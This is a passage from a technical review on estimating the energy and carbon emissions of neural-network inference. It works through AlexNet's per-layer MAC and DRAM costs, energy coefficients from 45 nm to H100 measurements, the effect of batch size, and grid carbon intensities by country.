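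The sparsity assumption overstates the savings from pruning weights on the chip that Chen describes, which skips work only for zero activations and does not compress weights. *Eyeriss v2* (2018) presents a successor that processes both weights and activations in compressed form. The newer chip completes 2,560 inferences per joule on a sparse version of MobileNet with a batch size of one, 2.5 times as many as the original chip on MobileNet, though part of that gain comes from the sparser network.

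### Results and the batch size behind them

Yang and colleagues express energy as a multiple of the energy used by one MAC. They estimate that AlexNet uses about 4 billion of these units. Its convolutional layers use 72% of that energy, even though its fully connected layers hold 96% of the weights. In GoogLeNet, arithmetic accounts for only 10% of the energy and moving feature maps for 68%. SqueezeNet has 51.8 times fewer weights than AlexNet but uses more energy (33% more, according to their earlier paper on pruning). It has more convolutional layers, and its feature maps stay large until the last few.

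The pruning paper also reports that a pruned SqueezeNet uses slightly less energy than a pruned GoogLeNet (4.61 billion units versus 4.76 billion), even though it performs more MACs per image (330 million versus 216 million).

The AlexNet total at first seems too low. The fully connected layers have 58.6 million weights and a DRAM access takes 200 units, so fetching each weight once would take 11.7 billion units, nearly three times the estimate for the whole network. Compression can't explain the difference, because the pruning paper counts all 60.95 million of AlexNet's weights as non-zero.

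The batch size explains this. The paper on the estimation method does not give its batch size, but the pruning paper, which reports nearly identical totals (3.97 billion units for AlexNet and 7.63 billion for GoogLeNet), uses batches of 44 images for AlexNet and 48 for the other two networks. Dividing 11.7 billion by 44 gives 0.27 billion units per image, well below the AlexNet total.

It is also well below the 1.1 billion units that the fully connected layers use in the estimate. The remainder must come from arithmetic, activations, movement on the chip and perhaps repeated fetches of the same weight. The published breakdown is by type of data, not memory level, so it doesn't separate these. Repeated fetches are plausible because the chip may read a weight more than once even when the batch is large. In Chen's example, the chip processes a batch of four images two at a time and reads every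 weight twice.

Batch size strongly affects the comparisons between networks. The last column below adds the DRAM reads that a batch size of one would require, assuming that the published estimates include one read of each weight per batch and that nothing else changes.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Published estimate (billion units) | Batch size of one (billion units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60.95 | 3.97 | 15.9 |
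| SqueezeNet | 1.24 | 5.28 | 5.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.99 | 7.63 | 9.0 |

When images are processed one at a time, AlexNet goes from using the least energy of the three networks to using the most, nearly three times as much as SqueezeNet. Its fully connected layers use about 79% of its energy, up from 28%. The findings that convolutional layers use most of the energy and that fewer weights need not save energy therefore depend on large batches. They may not apply to estimates for phones and wearable devices, which often have to process one image at a time.

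### Timeloop, Accelergy and theoretical limits

Yang and colleagues' online tool models one chip, while Timeloop and Accelergy, two programs released in 2019, cover many designs. *Energy Complexity of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Šíma, Vidnerová and Mrázek, describes how they work together. Timeloop takes a layer's shape and a description of an accelerator and searches for the best mapping, meaning the tile sizes, loop order and division of work among the processing elements. Accelergy estimates the energy of each candidate. Pellauer and colleagues say there are millions of possible mappings and consider detailed simulation too slow for searching them. The search gives a best case, so a chip whose software picks a worse mapping will use more energy.

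Šíma and colleagues looked for limits that hold for any chip. Their model has only two memory levels, a DRAM of unlimited size and a buffer of fixed size. A MAC can take place only when its weight, input and running total are all in the buffer.

For CONV3, one of their dataflows would need a buffer of only 179 words, enough for one output grid of 169 running totals, one 3×3 grid of weights and one input. The chip reads each weight once and writes each output once, but it reads the inputs again for each of the 384 filters. In total, it reads and writes 17.6 million words, compared with 598 million without reuse. Keeping all the inputs in the buffer as well would reduce this to the lower limit of 0.99 million words, but would require 43,434 words of storage, or 87 kB at 16 bits per word.

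The two-level model leaves out the energy that this second plan uses for buffer accesses. If the chip had no registers, every MAC would read an input from the 87 kB buffer and read and write a running total there. With the energy ratios of Yang and colleagues, these 449 million buffer accesses would use 2.7 billion units, while the DRAM accesses would use 0.2 billion.

Šíma and colleagues also prove a lower limit that depends on the size of the buffer. Any two of the three numbers in a MAC determine the third. A word that arrives in a buffer with 100 other words can therefore complete at most 50 new MACs, since each needs two of those words. With such a buffer, CONV3 needs at least 149.5 million ÷ 50 = 3.0 million DRAM accesses, three times the limit for perfect reuse. For a buffer of fixed size, this limit grows in proportion to the number of MACs, which gives some support for using operation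 counts as a measure of energy, at least when comparing layers on one chip.

To test the result, Šíma and colleagues ran Timeloop and Accelergy on 4,840 randomly chosen convolutional layers for Simba, another accelerator. They sorted the layers by a product roughly equal to the number of MACs and kept the lowest energy from every ten consecutive values. These minimum energies rose linearly with the product. But this selection removed layers that used more energy than others with similar MAC counts, and those layers are the ones that make MACs a poor guide to energy. The researchers also fitted the line's slope to the data, so the test supports linear growth but not a specific energy in joules. Timeloop and Accelergy only estimate energy, so the test compares one model with another.

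For fully connected layers, the limits are much closer together. Šíma, Cabessa and Vidnerová (2023), in *On Energy Complexity of Fully-Connected Layers*, prove that a chip processing one input vector at a time must read every weight once, and that their dataflow is nearly optimal for the remaining accesses. For FC6 with a 66-word buffer, their formulas give a minimum of 38.34 million accesses, and their dataflow needs 38.35 million. Even an unlimited buffer would save less than 2%. The shape of a fully connected layer therefore determines its DRAM traffic almost completely when the batch size is one. The traffic is less certain for convolutional layers and larger batches.

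### Layer fusion

All these counts treat each layer separately. CONV3 writes its 64,896 outputs to DRAM, and CONV4 reads them back as inputs. Layer fusion avoids this write and read by keeping the outputs on the chip for the next layer.

For one image, fusing CONV3 and CONV4 would save 129,792 words, or 7% of the two layers' combined minimum. With a batch of 64, the saving rises to half because activations make up most of the traffic. But the chip would have to store both layers' weights, which take 3.1 MB at 16 bits, to read them only once per batch while sending the images through one by one. This agrees with Sze and colleagues, who consider fusion an option for chips with a few megabytes of storage. Yang and colleagues add up the energy of separate layers, and both theoretical models also leave out fusion, so these methods can overestimate the memory traffic of a chip that fuses layers.

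## How many joules does one operation or one memory access cost?

Many estimates take their energy coefficients from a table Horowitz published in 2014 for 45-nanometre (nm) chips. The nanometre figure labels a generation of chip manufacturing, with smaller figures for newer generations, which have smaller transistors. In 2021, Jouppi and colleagues at Google updated the table for 7 nm chips in a paper on tensor processing units (TPUs), the company's own neural-network chips.

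*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, reproduces Horowitz's values. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) reproduces most of the 7 nm values. The memory rows below are converted to picojoules per bit.

| Operation | 45 nm (pJ) | 7 nm (pJ) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 0.007 | 4.3× |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.3× |
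| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 0.07 | 2.9× |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 1.48 | 2.1× |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.4× |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 | 2.8× |
| 32-bit floating-point MAC | 4.6 | 1.69 | 2.7× |
| 8 KB SRAM, per bit | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1.3× |
| External memory, per bit | 20 (DDR) | 3.9–7.0 (HBM2) | 3–5× |

DDR is ordinary DRAM, and HBM2 is the second generation of high-bandwidth memory. The MAC row is the sum of the energies of one multiplication and one addition. Using 4.6 pJ for a 7 nm chip overstates the energy of the arithmetic alone by a factor of 2.7.

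### Access width

An energy figure for one memory access is of little use without the number of bits accessed. Dally's slides give Horowitz's DRAM value as 640 pJ for 32 bits, while Lemieux and Overton list DDR memory at 1,300 pJ for 64 bits. Both come to about 20 pJ per bit. Horowitz's own range is 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, so the usual figure is the low end.

Using the wrong weight width changes the memory term proportionally. Han and colleagues calculate that weight fetches for their example network draw 12.8 W, which is right for 32-bit weights. With 16-bit weights, each fetch would take 320 pJ and the memory would draw 6.4 W.

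For HBM2, Jouppi and colleagues give 250 to 450 pJ per 64-bit access, counting only input/output energy. Lemieux and Overton use the midpoint, 350 pJ, or 5.5 pJ per bit. A per-bit figure assumes the chip uses every bit it fetches, which is reasonable for a layer that reads its weights in order but not for scattered reads.

### Why memory improved less than logic

Switching a transistor or a wire means charging it, which takes energy proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that on-chip wires have about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which hardly changes from one generation to the next. Charging one centimetre of wire to 0.65 V therefore takes ½ × 2 × 0.65² = 0.42 pJ, whatever the size of the transistors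 it connects. The paper gives a rough figure of 0.6 pJ for sending one bit across a modern chip, four times its figure for a 16-bit floating-point operation.

SRAM shares this problem because it needs long wires to reach its storage cells. It has also shrunk less than designers once expected. According to *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021), which summarizes the paper by Jouppi and colleagues, SRAM at 7 nm is about a fifth as dense as ideal scaling from 65 nm would have made it.

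The DRAM gain comes instead from connecting HBM to the processor with many short parallel wires, so each bit travels a shorter distance. A computer with ordinary DDR memory gets none of this gain, however new its processor. McLellan gives the DRAM improvement as 6.3-fold, but the figures of 1,300 pJ for DDR and 250 to 450 pJ for HBM2 imply only 2.9- to 5.2-fold.

### How many operations does one DRAM access equal?

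Published ratios of memory energy to arithmetic energy range from about 200 to well over 10,000, mostly because sources choose different operations and access widths.

| DRAM access | Operation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, 640 pJ | 32-bit floating-point MAC, 45 nm | 139 |
| 32 bits, 640 pJ | 32-bit integer multiplication, 45 nm | 206 |
| 32 bits, 640 pJ | 32-bit integer addition, 45 nm | 6,400 |
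| 64 bits, 1,300 pJ | 32-bit integer addition, 7 nm | 43,000 |
| 64 bits, 1,300 pJ | 8-bit integer addition, 7 nm | 186,000 |

The last ratio is in Lemieux and Overton's table, rounded to 185,000. It compares the energy of fetching eight 8-bit numbers with that of adding one. They also compare energy per bit, which lowers the ratio to 23,000. But both ratios use addition, the lowest-energy operation in the table, while neural networks mostly perform MACs.

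For a neural network, the useful comparison is between the energy to fetch one number and the energy to perform one MAC on numbers of the same width. In Horowitz's table, a 16-bit floating-point MAC takes 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 pJ and a 16-bit fetch takes 320 pJ, or 213 times as much, which is close to the ratio of 200 that Yang and colleagues assume for their chip.

### Number formats

In the 7 nm table, going from 8-bit to 32-bit integers raises the energy of a multiplication 21-fold but that of an addition only about fourfold. The increase for multiplication is roughly consistent with Yang and colleagues' assumption that this energy grows quadratically with bit width.

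The next table uses the 7 nm values and 5.5 pJ per bit for HBM2. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with the same exponent length as the standard 32-bit format but a shorter significand. Chips often keep the running total in a wider format than the weights and activations, so the table uses 32-bit totals for the two narrow formats.

| Weights and activations | One MAC (pJ) | One fetch from HBM2 (pJ) | Ratio |
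|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.69 | 175 | 104 |
| Bfloat16 | 0.59 | 88 | 148 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.10 | 44 | 438 |

Going from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers cuts the arithmetic energy 17-fold and the memory energy fourfold. If the number of accesses stays the same, memory therefore takes a larger share of the total energy in a low-precision network. Keeping the running total in bfloat16 would also reduce the energy of the MAC in the second row from 0.59 pJ to 0.32 pJ.

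### Instruction overhead

Horowitz's arithmetic figures cover only the circuit that adds or multiplies. A programmable processor also uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and to fetch its operands. Dally puts this overhead at 30 pJ per instruction on a GPU, using energy figures for a 45 nm process.

| GPU instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | With overhead (pJ) | Overhead's share of the total |
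|---|---|---|---|
| Half-precision (16-bit) multiply-add | 1.5 | 31.5 | 95% |
| Half-precision four-element dot product | 6 | 36 | 83% |
| Half-precision matrix multiply | 110 | 140 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiply | 160 | 190 | 16% |

Dally's slide gives the overheads as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are percentages of the arithmetic energy, but the last two fit only as percentages of the total energy. As a percentage of arithmetic energy, the overhead of the half-precision matrix instruction would be 27% rather than 22%.

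The matrix instructions run on tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Nvidia's first tensor cores, in the 2017 Volta generation, worked on 4×4 blocks, and multiplying two such blocks takes 64 MACs. If Dally's half-precision matrix instruction also does 64 MACs, it uses 2.2 pJ per MAC, including overhead, compared with 31.5 pJ for the single multiply-add. AlexNet's third layer, which has 149.5 million MACs, would then take 0.33 mJ with the matrix instruction and 4.7 mJ with single multiply-adds. The table alone, without overhead, gives 0.22 mJ in both cases.

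General-purpose processors have even more overhead. Dally gives 250 pJ for one instruction on an Arm A-15, a core that reorders instructions to run faster, whereas a 16-bit integer addition in the same 28 nm generation takes 0.032 pJ. By contrast, the TPU arranges its arithmetic units in a 256×256 grid, called a systolic array, in which numbers pass from one unit to its neighbours without returning to memory. Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that this design reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per computation more than tenfold.

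Per-operation figures alone can be misleading about which of two methods uses less energy. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two ways of multiplying 32-bit matrices on the GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One uses the GPU's ordinary 32-bit units, and the other builds each 32-bit product from nine bfloat16 products on the tensor cores. By the 7 nm table, nine bfloat16 multiplications and nine 32-bit additions take 5.3 pJ, three times as much as one 32-bit MAC. Yet for matrices of size 2,048 or larger, the bfloat16 method was about 40% more power-efficient on average, because the ordinary units drew less power but took more than twice as long.

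### Coefficients measured on GPUs

Measurements on real chips include the overhead. Antepara and colleagues (2025) ran microbenchmarks, small programs that repeat one kind of operation to isolate its energy, on Nvidia's A100 and H100. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao et al., 2026) quotes the A100 results, and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli et al., 2026) uses the H100 results to estimate the energy of language models.

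| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP on tensor cores | 0.70 pJ | 0.52 pJ |
| 16-bit FLOP on ordinary (vector) units | 12.97 pJ | |
| Shared memory (SRAM beside the arithmetic units), per bit | 1.6 pJ | |
| L2 cache (SRAM shared by the whole chip), per bit | 4.7 pJ | |
| HBM, per bit | 13.1 pJ | 11.7 pJ |

The arithmetic figures are per FLOP, and a MAC is two FLOPs, so a MAC takes 1.40 pJ on the A100 and 1.04 pJ on the H100. The A100 figure is 2.4 times the 0.59 pJ calculated above for bfloat16. Some of the difference may come from the number format, but most of it is probably the energy used to deliver instructions and numbers to the tensor cores.

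On the A100, a FLOP takes 18 times as much energy on the vector units as on the tensor cores. Dally's figures, for a much older process, imply a factor of 14 between single multiply-adds and matrix instructions. A GPU estimate therefore has to specify which units run each operation. Convolutions and fully connected layers in 16-bit formats can use the tensor cores, while element-wise steps such as activation functions run on the vector units.

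The HBM figures are about twice the 5.5 pJ in the 7 nm table because they cover a longer route. Karfakis and colleagues divide the A100's 13.1 pJ into 4.6 pJ for the DRAM and 8.5 pJ for moving the bit across the GPU. The DRAM part agrees fairly well with other published values. Ho and colleagues give about 5 pJ per bit for DRAM. In the presentation *Processor Memory Integration*, AMD researcher Wittig (2026) gives about 3.5 pJ for HBM and 12 pJ for memory elsewhere on the circuit board. Pawlowski (2023), in a slide presentation from the memory manufacturer Micron, gives only an upper limit of 10 pJ per bit for DRAM. An estimate that uses one of these lower figures needs to add the energy of moving data across the chip, which the measured coefficient already includes.

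On the H100, fetching a 16-bit number takes 187 pJ, or 180 times as much energy as a MAC. The ratio has hardly changed since Horowitz's table, although both energies have fallen. The measured MAC energy includes overhead that the older figure omits, and the measured fetch energy includes moving the data across the chip.

Even a measured coefficient varies with the data and the voltage. Karfakis and colleagues use 0.37 pJ instead of 0.70 pJ for tensor-core operations on zeros that pad out an incomplete block, because zeros switch fewer transistors. They also scale the coefficients with the square of the voltage when the clock speed changes, so a 10% lower voltage would reduce each by 19%. The coefficients also exclude static power, which is the main reason *FCDC* (2026) measured 20 to 1,800 times more energy on an Nvidia A40 than a model based on FLOPs and memory traffic predicted.

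### Measuring every instruction

A count of MACs and memory accesses misses many of the instructions a GPU executes, such as those that calculate addresses and control loops. *Wattchmen* (Tran, Maiterth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that assigns an energy to each of these instructions.

No test program consists of only one instruction. One of Tran and colleagues' integer tests, for example, is 58% one kind of addition and 40% another. To separate the energy of each instruction, they treat the tests as a system of equations. Suppose a loop with two additions and two multiplications uses 60 pJ, and adding two more multiplications raises this to 100 pJ. The extra multiplications take 20 pJ each, which leaves 10 pJ for each addition. For the V100, the data-centre GPU of the Volta generation, they solve 90 such equations for 90 instructions, with the condition that no energy may be negative.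 They run each test five times, for 180 seconds each time, so that the power and temperature settle, and subtract the power that the GPU draws without doing useful work.

To predict a program's energy, they multiply its instruction counts by these energies, using its cache hit rates to determine which level of memory served each read. They then add back the power they subtracted, multiplied by the running time. They assign each untested instruction the average energy of similar instructions. On the H100, the tests alone cover 66% of the instructions in the programs, and the averages raise this to 92%.

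Wattchmen's predictions were off by an average of 14% across 16 scientific, graph and machine-learning workloads on the V100. AccelWattch, an earlier GPU power model, was off by 32% on the same workloads, even though its developers had validated it on a V100. After Tran and colleagues repeated the tests on two other GPUs, Wattchmen's average error was 11% on the A100 and 12% on the H100.

The V100 results also show that coefficients can differ between two copies of the same chip. Water-cooled V100s used 12% less energy than air-cooled ones on five of the programs. The energies of individual instructions on the two systems were almost perfectly proportional, so measuring 10% of them on the water-cooled system and calculating the rest gave an error of 13%.

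To reach this accuracy, Wattchmen needs the running time, instruction counts and cache hit rates, which all come from running the finished program on a GPU. A designer with only a list of layers would have to predict these values, and the published errors don't include mistakes in that prediction.

### Chips of 2025 and 2026

For the newest chips, manufacturers and researchers tend to publish comparisons of whole workloads rather than picojoules per operation. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch, 2025) reports 32% better energy efficiency for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, than for the previous generation's H200. This means the B200 uses about 24% less energy for the same work, but the figure doesn't separate savings in arithmetic from savings in memory. Google Cloud reports that its Ironwood TPU emits 3.7 times less CO2 equivalent per FLOP than the TPU v5p, based on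 data from January 2026. This figure includes manufacturing emissions and depends on how busy the chips were, so it can't be converted into an energy coefficient.

Scaling the H100's coefficients by such a ratio assumes that every coefficient improved by the same proportion. That assumption is doubtful, because from the A100 to the H100 the energy per tensor-core FLOP fell by 26% while the energy per HBM bit fell by only 11%.

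Stacking memory on top of the processor could reduce the memory term far more. Wittig gives about 0.2 pJ per bit for this connection, compared with 3.5 pJ for HBM. But if moving the bit across the processor still took 8.5 pJ, as on the A100, the total would fall only from 13.1 to 8.7 pJ. To get the full benefit, designers would also have to shorten the route on the chip.

### FLOPS per watt from a specification sheet

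The efficiency estimate needs only a chip's peak FLOPS per watt of rated power, but the result depends heavily on which peak the user picks. For the A100, Cerar and colleagues use 445.7 billion FLOPS per watt, which appears to be 156 trillion FLOPS divided by 350 W. The 156 trillion figure is the chip's peak in TensorFloat-32, a tensor-core format that keeps only 19 of a number's 32 bits. The A100's peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 19.5 trillion FLOPS, an eighth as much.

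With this lower peak, the estimate for AlexNet rises from about 3 mJ to 25 mJ. The 3 mJ estimate is reasonable only if the software runs the network in TensorFloat-32.

The power rating is also doubtful. *Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications* (2025) lists an 80 GB A100 at 300 W, and Karfakis and colleagues refer to a 400 W version. These ratings would make the TensorFloat-32 figure 520 or 390 billion FLOPS per watt, respectively.

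Newer chips have more than one peak speed. For the H100, Dally lists a second peak, twice as high, for sparse networks, which a user can reach only if half of the weights are zeros in a regular pattern. The table below uses Dally's rounded 8-bit figures and, for 16 bits, the more exact 989.4 trillion FLOPS that Ho and colleagues quote.

| Chip and format | Peak (trillion FLOPS) | Power (W) | Billion FLOPS per watt | pJ per FLOP |
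|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, ordinary 32-bit | 19.5 | 350 | 56 | 17.9 |
| A100, TensorFloat-32 | 156 | 350 | 446 | 2.2 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989.4 | 700 | 1,413 | 0.71 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2,000 | 700 | 2,857 | 0.35 |
| H100, 8-bit, sparse | 4,000 | 700 | 5,714 | 0.18 |

From the first row to the last, the energy per FLOP falls about a hundredfold, mostly because of the number format, the tensor cores and sparsity. Dally similarly attributes the thousandfold rise in the peak speed of Nvidia's chips over ten years to number formats (a factor of about 16), complex instructions (12.5), sparsity (2) and the manufacturing process (only 2.5). Dally's slide on the H100 gives an 8-bit efficiency of 9 trillion operations per second per watt, which is higher than even the sparse peak divided by 700 W.

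These coefficients also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the specified efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years. A coefficient from a four-year-old chip would overstate a current chip's energy per operation about fourfold.

The measured coefficients can be used to check the H100's specification-sheet figure of 0.71 pJ per 16-bit FLOP. At 0.52 pJ per FLOP, running the tensor cores at their full 989.4 trillion FLOPS would draw 514 W, leaving 186 W of the rated 700 W for memory and everything else. Reading HBM at the full 3.4 terabytes per second that Dally lists would take 318 W at 11.68 pJ per bit. The chip couldn't sustain both peaks within its power limit, so the 0.71 pJ figure applies only to layers that reuse their data well. A fully connected layer with a batch size of one performs two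 FLOPs for every 16-bit weight it fetches, and the fetch alone takes 187 pJ, or 93 pJ per FLOP, which is more than 130 times the specification-sheet figure.

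## How do the counts become joules and grams of CO2 for a whole network?

The first estimate for AlexNet uses the bottom-up formula with Horowitz's 45 nm values for 32-bit numbers, which are 4.6 pJ per MAC and 640 pJ per DRAM access.

### AlexNet with the 45 nm coefficients

CONV3's 149.5 million MACs take 0.69 mJ. With perfect reuse, the layer also moves 992,896 words to or from DRAM, which takes 0.64 mJ, for a total of 1.3 mJ. Without any reuse, it would move 598 million words and use 383 mJ, 290 times as much energy.

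FC6 has a quarter as many MACs as CONV3, and its MACs use only 0.17 mJ. But for a single image the chip must fetch all 37.7 million of the layer's weights, which brings the total to 24 mJ, 18 times CONV3's. The table gives the same calculation for every layer, assuming a batch size of one and perfect reuse.

| Layer | Arithmetic (mJ) | DRAM (mJ) | Total (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
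| CONV2 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.39 |
| CONV3 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
| CONV4 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| CONV5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| FC6 | 0.17 | 24.17 | 24.34 |
| FC7 | 0.08 | 10.74 | 10.82 |
| FC8 | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Total | 3.33 | 39.70 | 43.03 |

One run of AlexNet comes to about 43 mJ. The three fully connected layers use 88% of this energy, although they do only 8% of the arithmetic.

Without reuse, the total would be 1.86 J, and CONV3 would use four times as much energy as FC6 instead of an eighteenth as much. For convolutional layers, the perfect-reuse figures are much closer to practice. The Eyeriss chip came within a fifth of the lower limit on DRAM accesses.

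The 43 mJ excludes all data movement on the chip. Horowitz's figure for a small SRAM is about 5 pJ per 32-bit access. If each MAC needed three reads and one write at 5 pJ each, AlexNet would use another 15 mJ. Registers use less energy than SRAM and a large shared buffer uses more, so 15 mJ is only a rough estimate of the omitted energy.

The estimates of Yang and colleagues include on-chip data movement, which the simple calculation omits. For AlexNet at a batch size of one, their figures imply the energy of 15.9 billion MACs. At 1.5 pJ each, the energy of a 16-bit MAC in Horowitz's table, this is 24 mJ. The simple calculation with 16-bit coefficients gives 21 mJ. The two estimates are close mainly because the same 61 million weight fetches dominate both. At the batch size of 44 that Yang and colleagues used, their estimate is 6.0 mJ per image and the simple one is 1.9 mJ, so omitting on-chip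 movement matters a great deal for large batches, though little for single images.

### Newer coefficients and larger batches

The next table repeats the calculation with the 7 nm coefficients. The last row is the efficiency estimate for an A100, based on its TensorFloat-32 peak.

| Coefficients | Batch of 1 (mJ per image) | Batch of 64 (mJ per image) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm, 32-bit, DDR memory | 43.0 | 4.6 |
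| 7 nm, 32-bit, DDR memory | 40.9 | 2.5 |
| 7 nm, 32-bit, HBM2 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| 7 nm, bfloat16, HBM2 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 nm, 8-bit integer, HBM2 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| A100, FLOPs ÷ FLOPS per watt | 3.3 | 3.3 |

For single images, a newer processor with the old kind of memory saves only 5%. Replacing the memory as well saves 72%. With a batch of 64, the newer processor alone saves 46%, because arithmetic then accounts for most of the total.

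The efficiency estimate of about 3 mJ almost equals the 3.33 mJ of arithmetic in the first table only by coincidence. The A100's rating works out to 4.5 pJ per MAC, close to Horowitz's 4.6 pJ, but Horowitz's value covers only a multiplier and adder on an old process, while the A100's covers a whole modern card at peak speed.

Comparing the A100 figure with the 7 nm coefficients is more informative. At 1.69 pJ per MAC, AlexNet's arithmetic takes 1.2 mJ, which leaves 2.0 mJ of the efficiency estimate for memory, instructions and everything else. With a batch of one, DRAM traffic alone takes 10.9 mJ, so the efficiency estimate is much too low. With a batch of 64, it takes only 0.35 mJ per image, and the efficiency estimate is about twice the bottom-up one. The overheads that the bottom-up formula omits could account for the difference.

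The two methods differ more for single layers. Dividing FLOPs by the A100's rating gives 0.67 mJ for CONV3 and 0.17 mJ for FC6, while the 7 nm coefficients with HBM2 give 0.43 mJ and 6.7 mJ for a single image. The estimates are within a factor of two for the convolutional layer but differ 39-fold for the fully connected one, which reverses which layer appears to use more energy. A designer trying to make AlexNet more efficient on a phone would start with the wrong layer if they relied only on the estimate from the A100's rating.

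### From joules to grams

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the conversion is

grams of CO2 = joules ÷ 3,600,000 × PUE × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Carbon intensity is the grams of CO2 equivalent (CO2e) emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. CO2e includes other greenhouse gases, weighted by their warming effect.

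For AlexNet at 43 mJ, a PUE of 1 and 400 g per kilowatt-hour:

1. 0.043 J ÷ 3,600,000 = 0.000000012 kWh
2. 0.000000012 kWh × 1 × 400 g = 0.0000048 g

One inference emits about 5 micrograms, and a million inferences emit about 5 g. The A100 efficiency estimate gives 0.36 g per million.

In the formula, the energy of a computation does not depend on where it runs. Xu, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures*, trained three image networks on the same type of hardware in Taiwan, Oregon and South Carolina. Emissions differed significantly between the sites and were highest in Taiwan. Energy did not differ significantly, though for one network it ranged from 0.106 to 0.135 kWh. Xu and colleagues attribute this variation to how their software estimates carbon intensity, but carbon intensity is used only after the energy has been calculated,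 so the cause must be something else.

### Data-centre overhead

The extra energy in a PUE above 1 goes mostly to cooling and power distribution. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a tool for estimating the energy of AI services, uses 1.45 as the average for US data centres. Berget AI, a Swedish company that runs AI models for customers, gives about 1.15 for Nordic sites cooled by outside air and values approaching 1.8 for hot climates in *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026). Raising the PUE from 1.15 to 1.8 on the same grid increases AlexNet's emissions by 57%.

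PUE multiplies the energy used by all the computing equipment in the building. If an estimate covers only the GPU, the energy used by the rest of the server (its CPU, fans and power supply) must be added before PUE is applied. PUE doesn't apply to a network running on a phone.

### Carbon intensity by country

For UK grid electricity, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2026) gives an official figure of 131 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, based on 2025 data. Including the electricity lost between the power station and the customer raises this to 144 g. For the US, Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid* (2026) lists an average of 341 g, taken from the 2026 release of eGRID, a database of US power-plant emissions. That release uses 2024 data. Cornerstone's *Emission Factors Hub 2026* (2026) uses the same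 release and follows the US Environmental Protection Agency's method.

The other values in the table come from Berget AI, which takes them from energy agencies and the research group Ember. The last column assumes 43 mJ per inference and a PUE of 1.

| Grid | Year of data | g CO2e per kWh | g per million AlexNet runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2024 | 8 | 0.1 |
| UK | 2025 | 131 | 1.6 |
| Ireland | 2024 | 224 | 2.7 |
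| Texas | 2023 | 333 | 4.0 |
| Germany | 2024 | 337 | 4.0 |
| US | 2024 | 341 | 4.1 |
| World | 2024 | 470 | 5.6 |

A data centre can also generate its own power. The CLEER dashboard's default scenario is an on-site gas generator that emits 640 g per kilowatt-hour. With that generator and a PUE of 1.45, a million AlexNet runs emit 11 g. In Sweden, with a PUE of 1.15, they emit 0.11 g, about a hundredth as much for the same joules.

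Berget AI used its method to estimate that a typical request to Kimi K3, a language model, causes 0.38 g of CO2 emissions in Sweden and 3.2 g in Texas. The Texas figure is only 8.5 times higher, although the grids' carbon intensities differ 42-fold, because most of the Swedish figure comes from manufacturing the hardware. Emissions from electricity alone are about 70 times higher in Texas, and the extra cooling there explains most of the gap between 42 and 70. Berget AI corrected its results on the day of release after reviewing its grid data, raising Ireland's figure from 1.2 to 1.6 g and lowering Texas's from 3.9 to 3.2 g with no change in the computation.

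Official figures change for similar reasons. The UK figure fell by 26%, from 177 g in the 2025 edition to 131 g in the 2026 edition. Bert, Bahou and Robertson (2026), in *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting*, attribute 16 percentage points to changes in the power supply between 2023 and 2024 and three to changes between 2024 and 2025. The remaining six or seven points come from changes in the method. The 2025 edition used data from 2023, so anyone who applied it to electricity used in 2025 overstated the emissions.

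One step in the UK method appears to be a mistake. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero multiplies the grams per kilowatt-hour of UK generation by 94.3%, the share of that generation used within the UK. But exports reduce grams and kilowatt-hours in the same proportion, so they shouldn't change the ratio. UK generation emits 155.6 g per kilowatt-hour, and imports make up 15.5% of the supply. Even if those imports were carbon-free, the supply would average 131.5 g, slightly more than the published 131.0 g. Without the multiplication, the result would be about 138 g, or 6% higher.

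US sources also differ slightly. For 2023, the Energy Information Administration's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?* gives 0.81 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, or 367 g, while the EPA's eGRID figure is equivalent to 350 g. Regional figures can be higher than the national average. EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) lists 904 pounds of CO2e per megawatt-hour for Alaska's main grid, or 410 g per kilowatt-hour.

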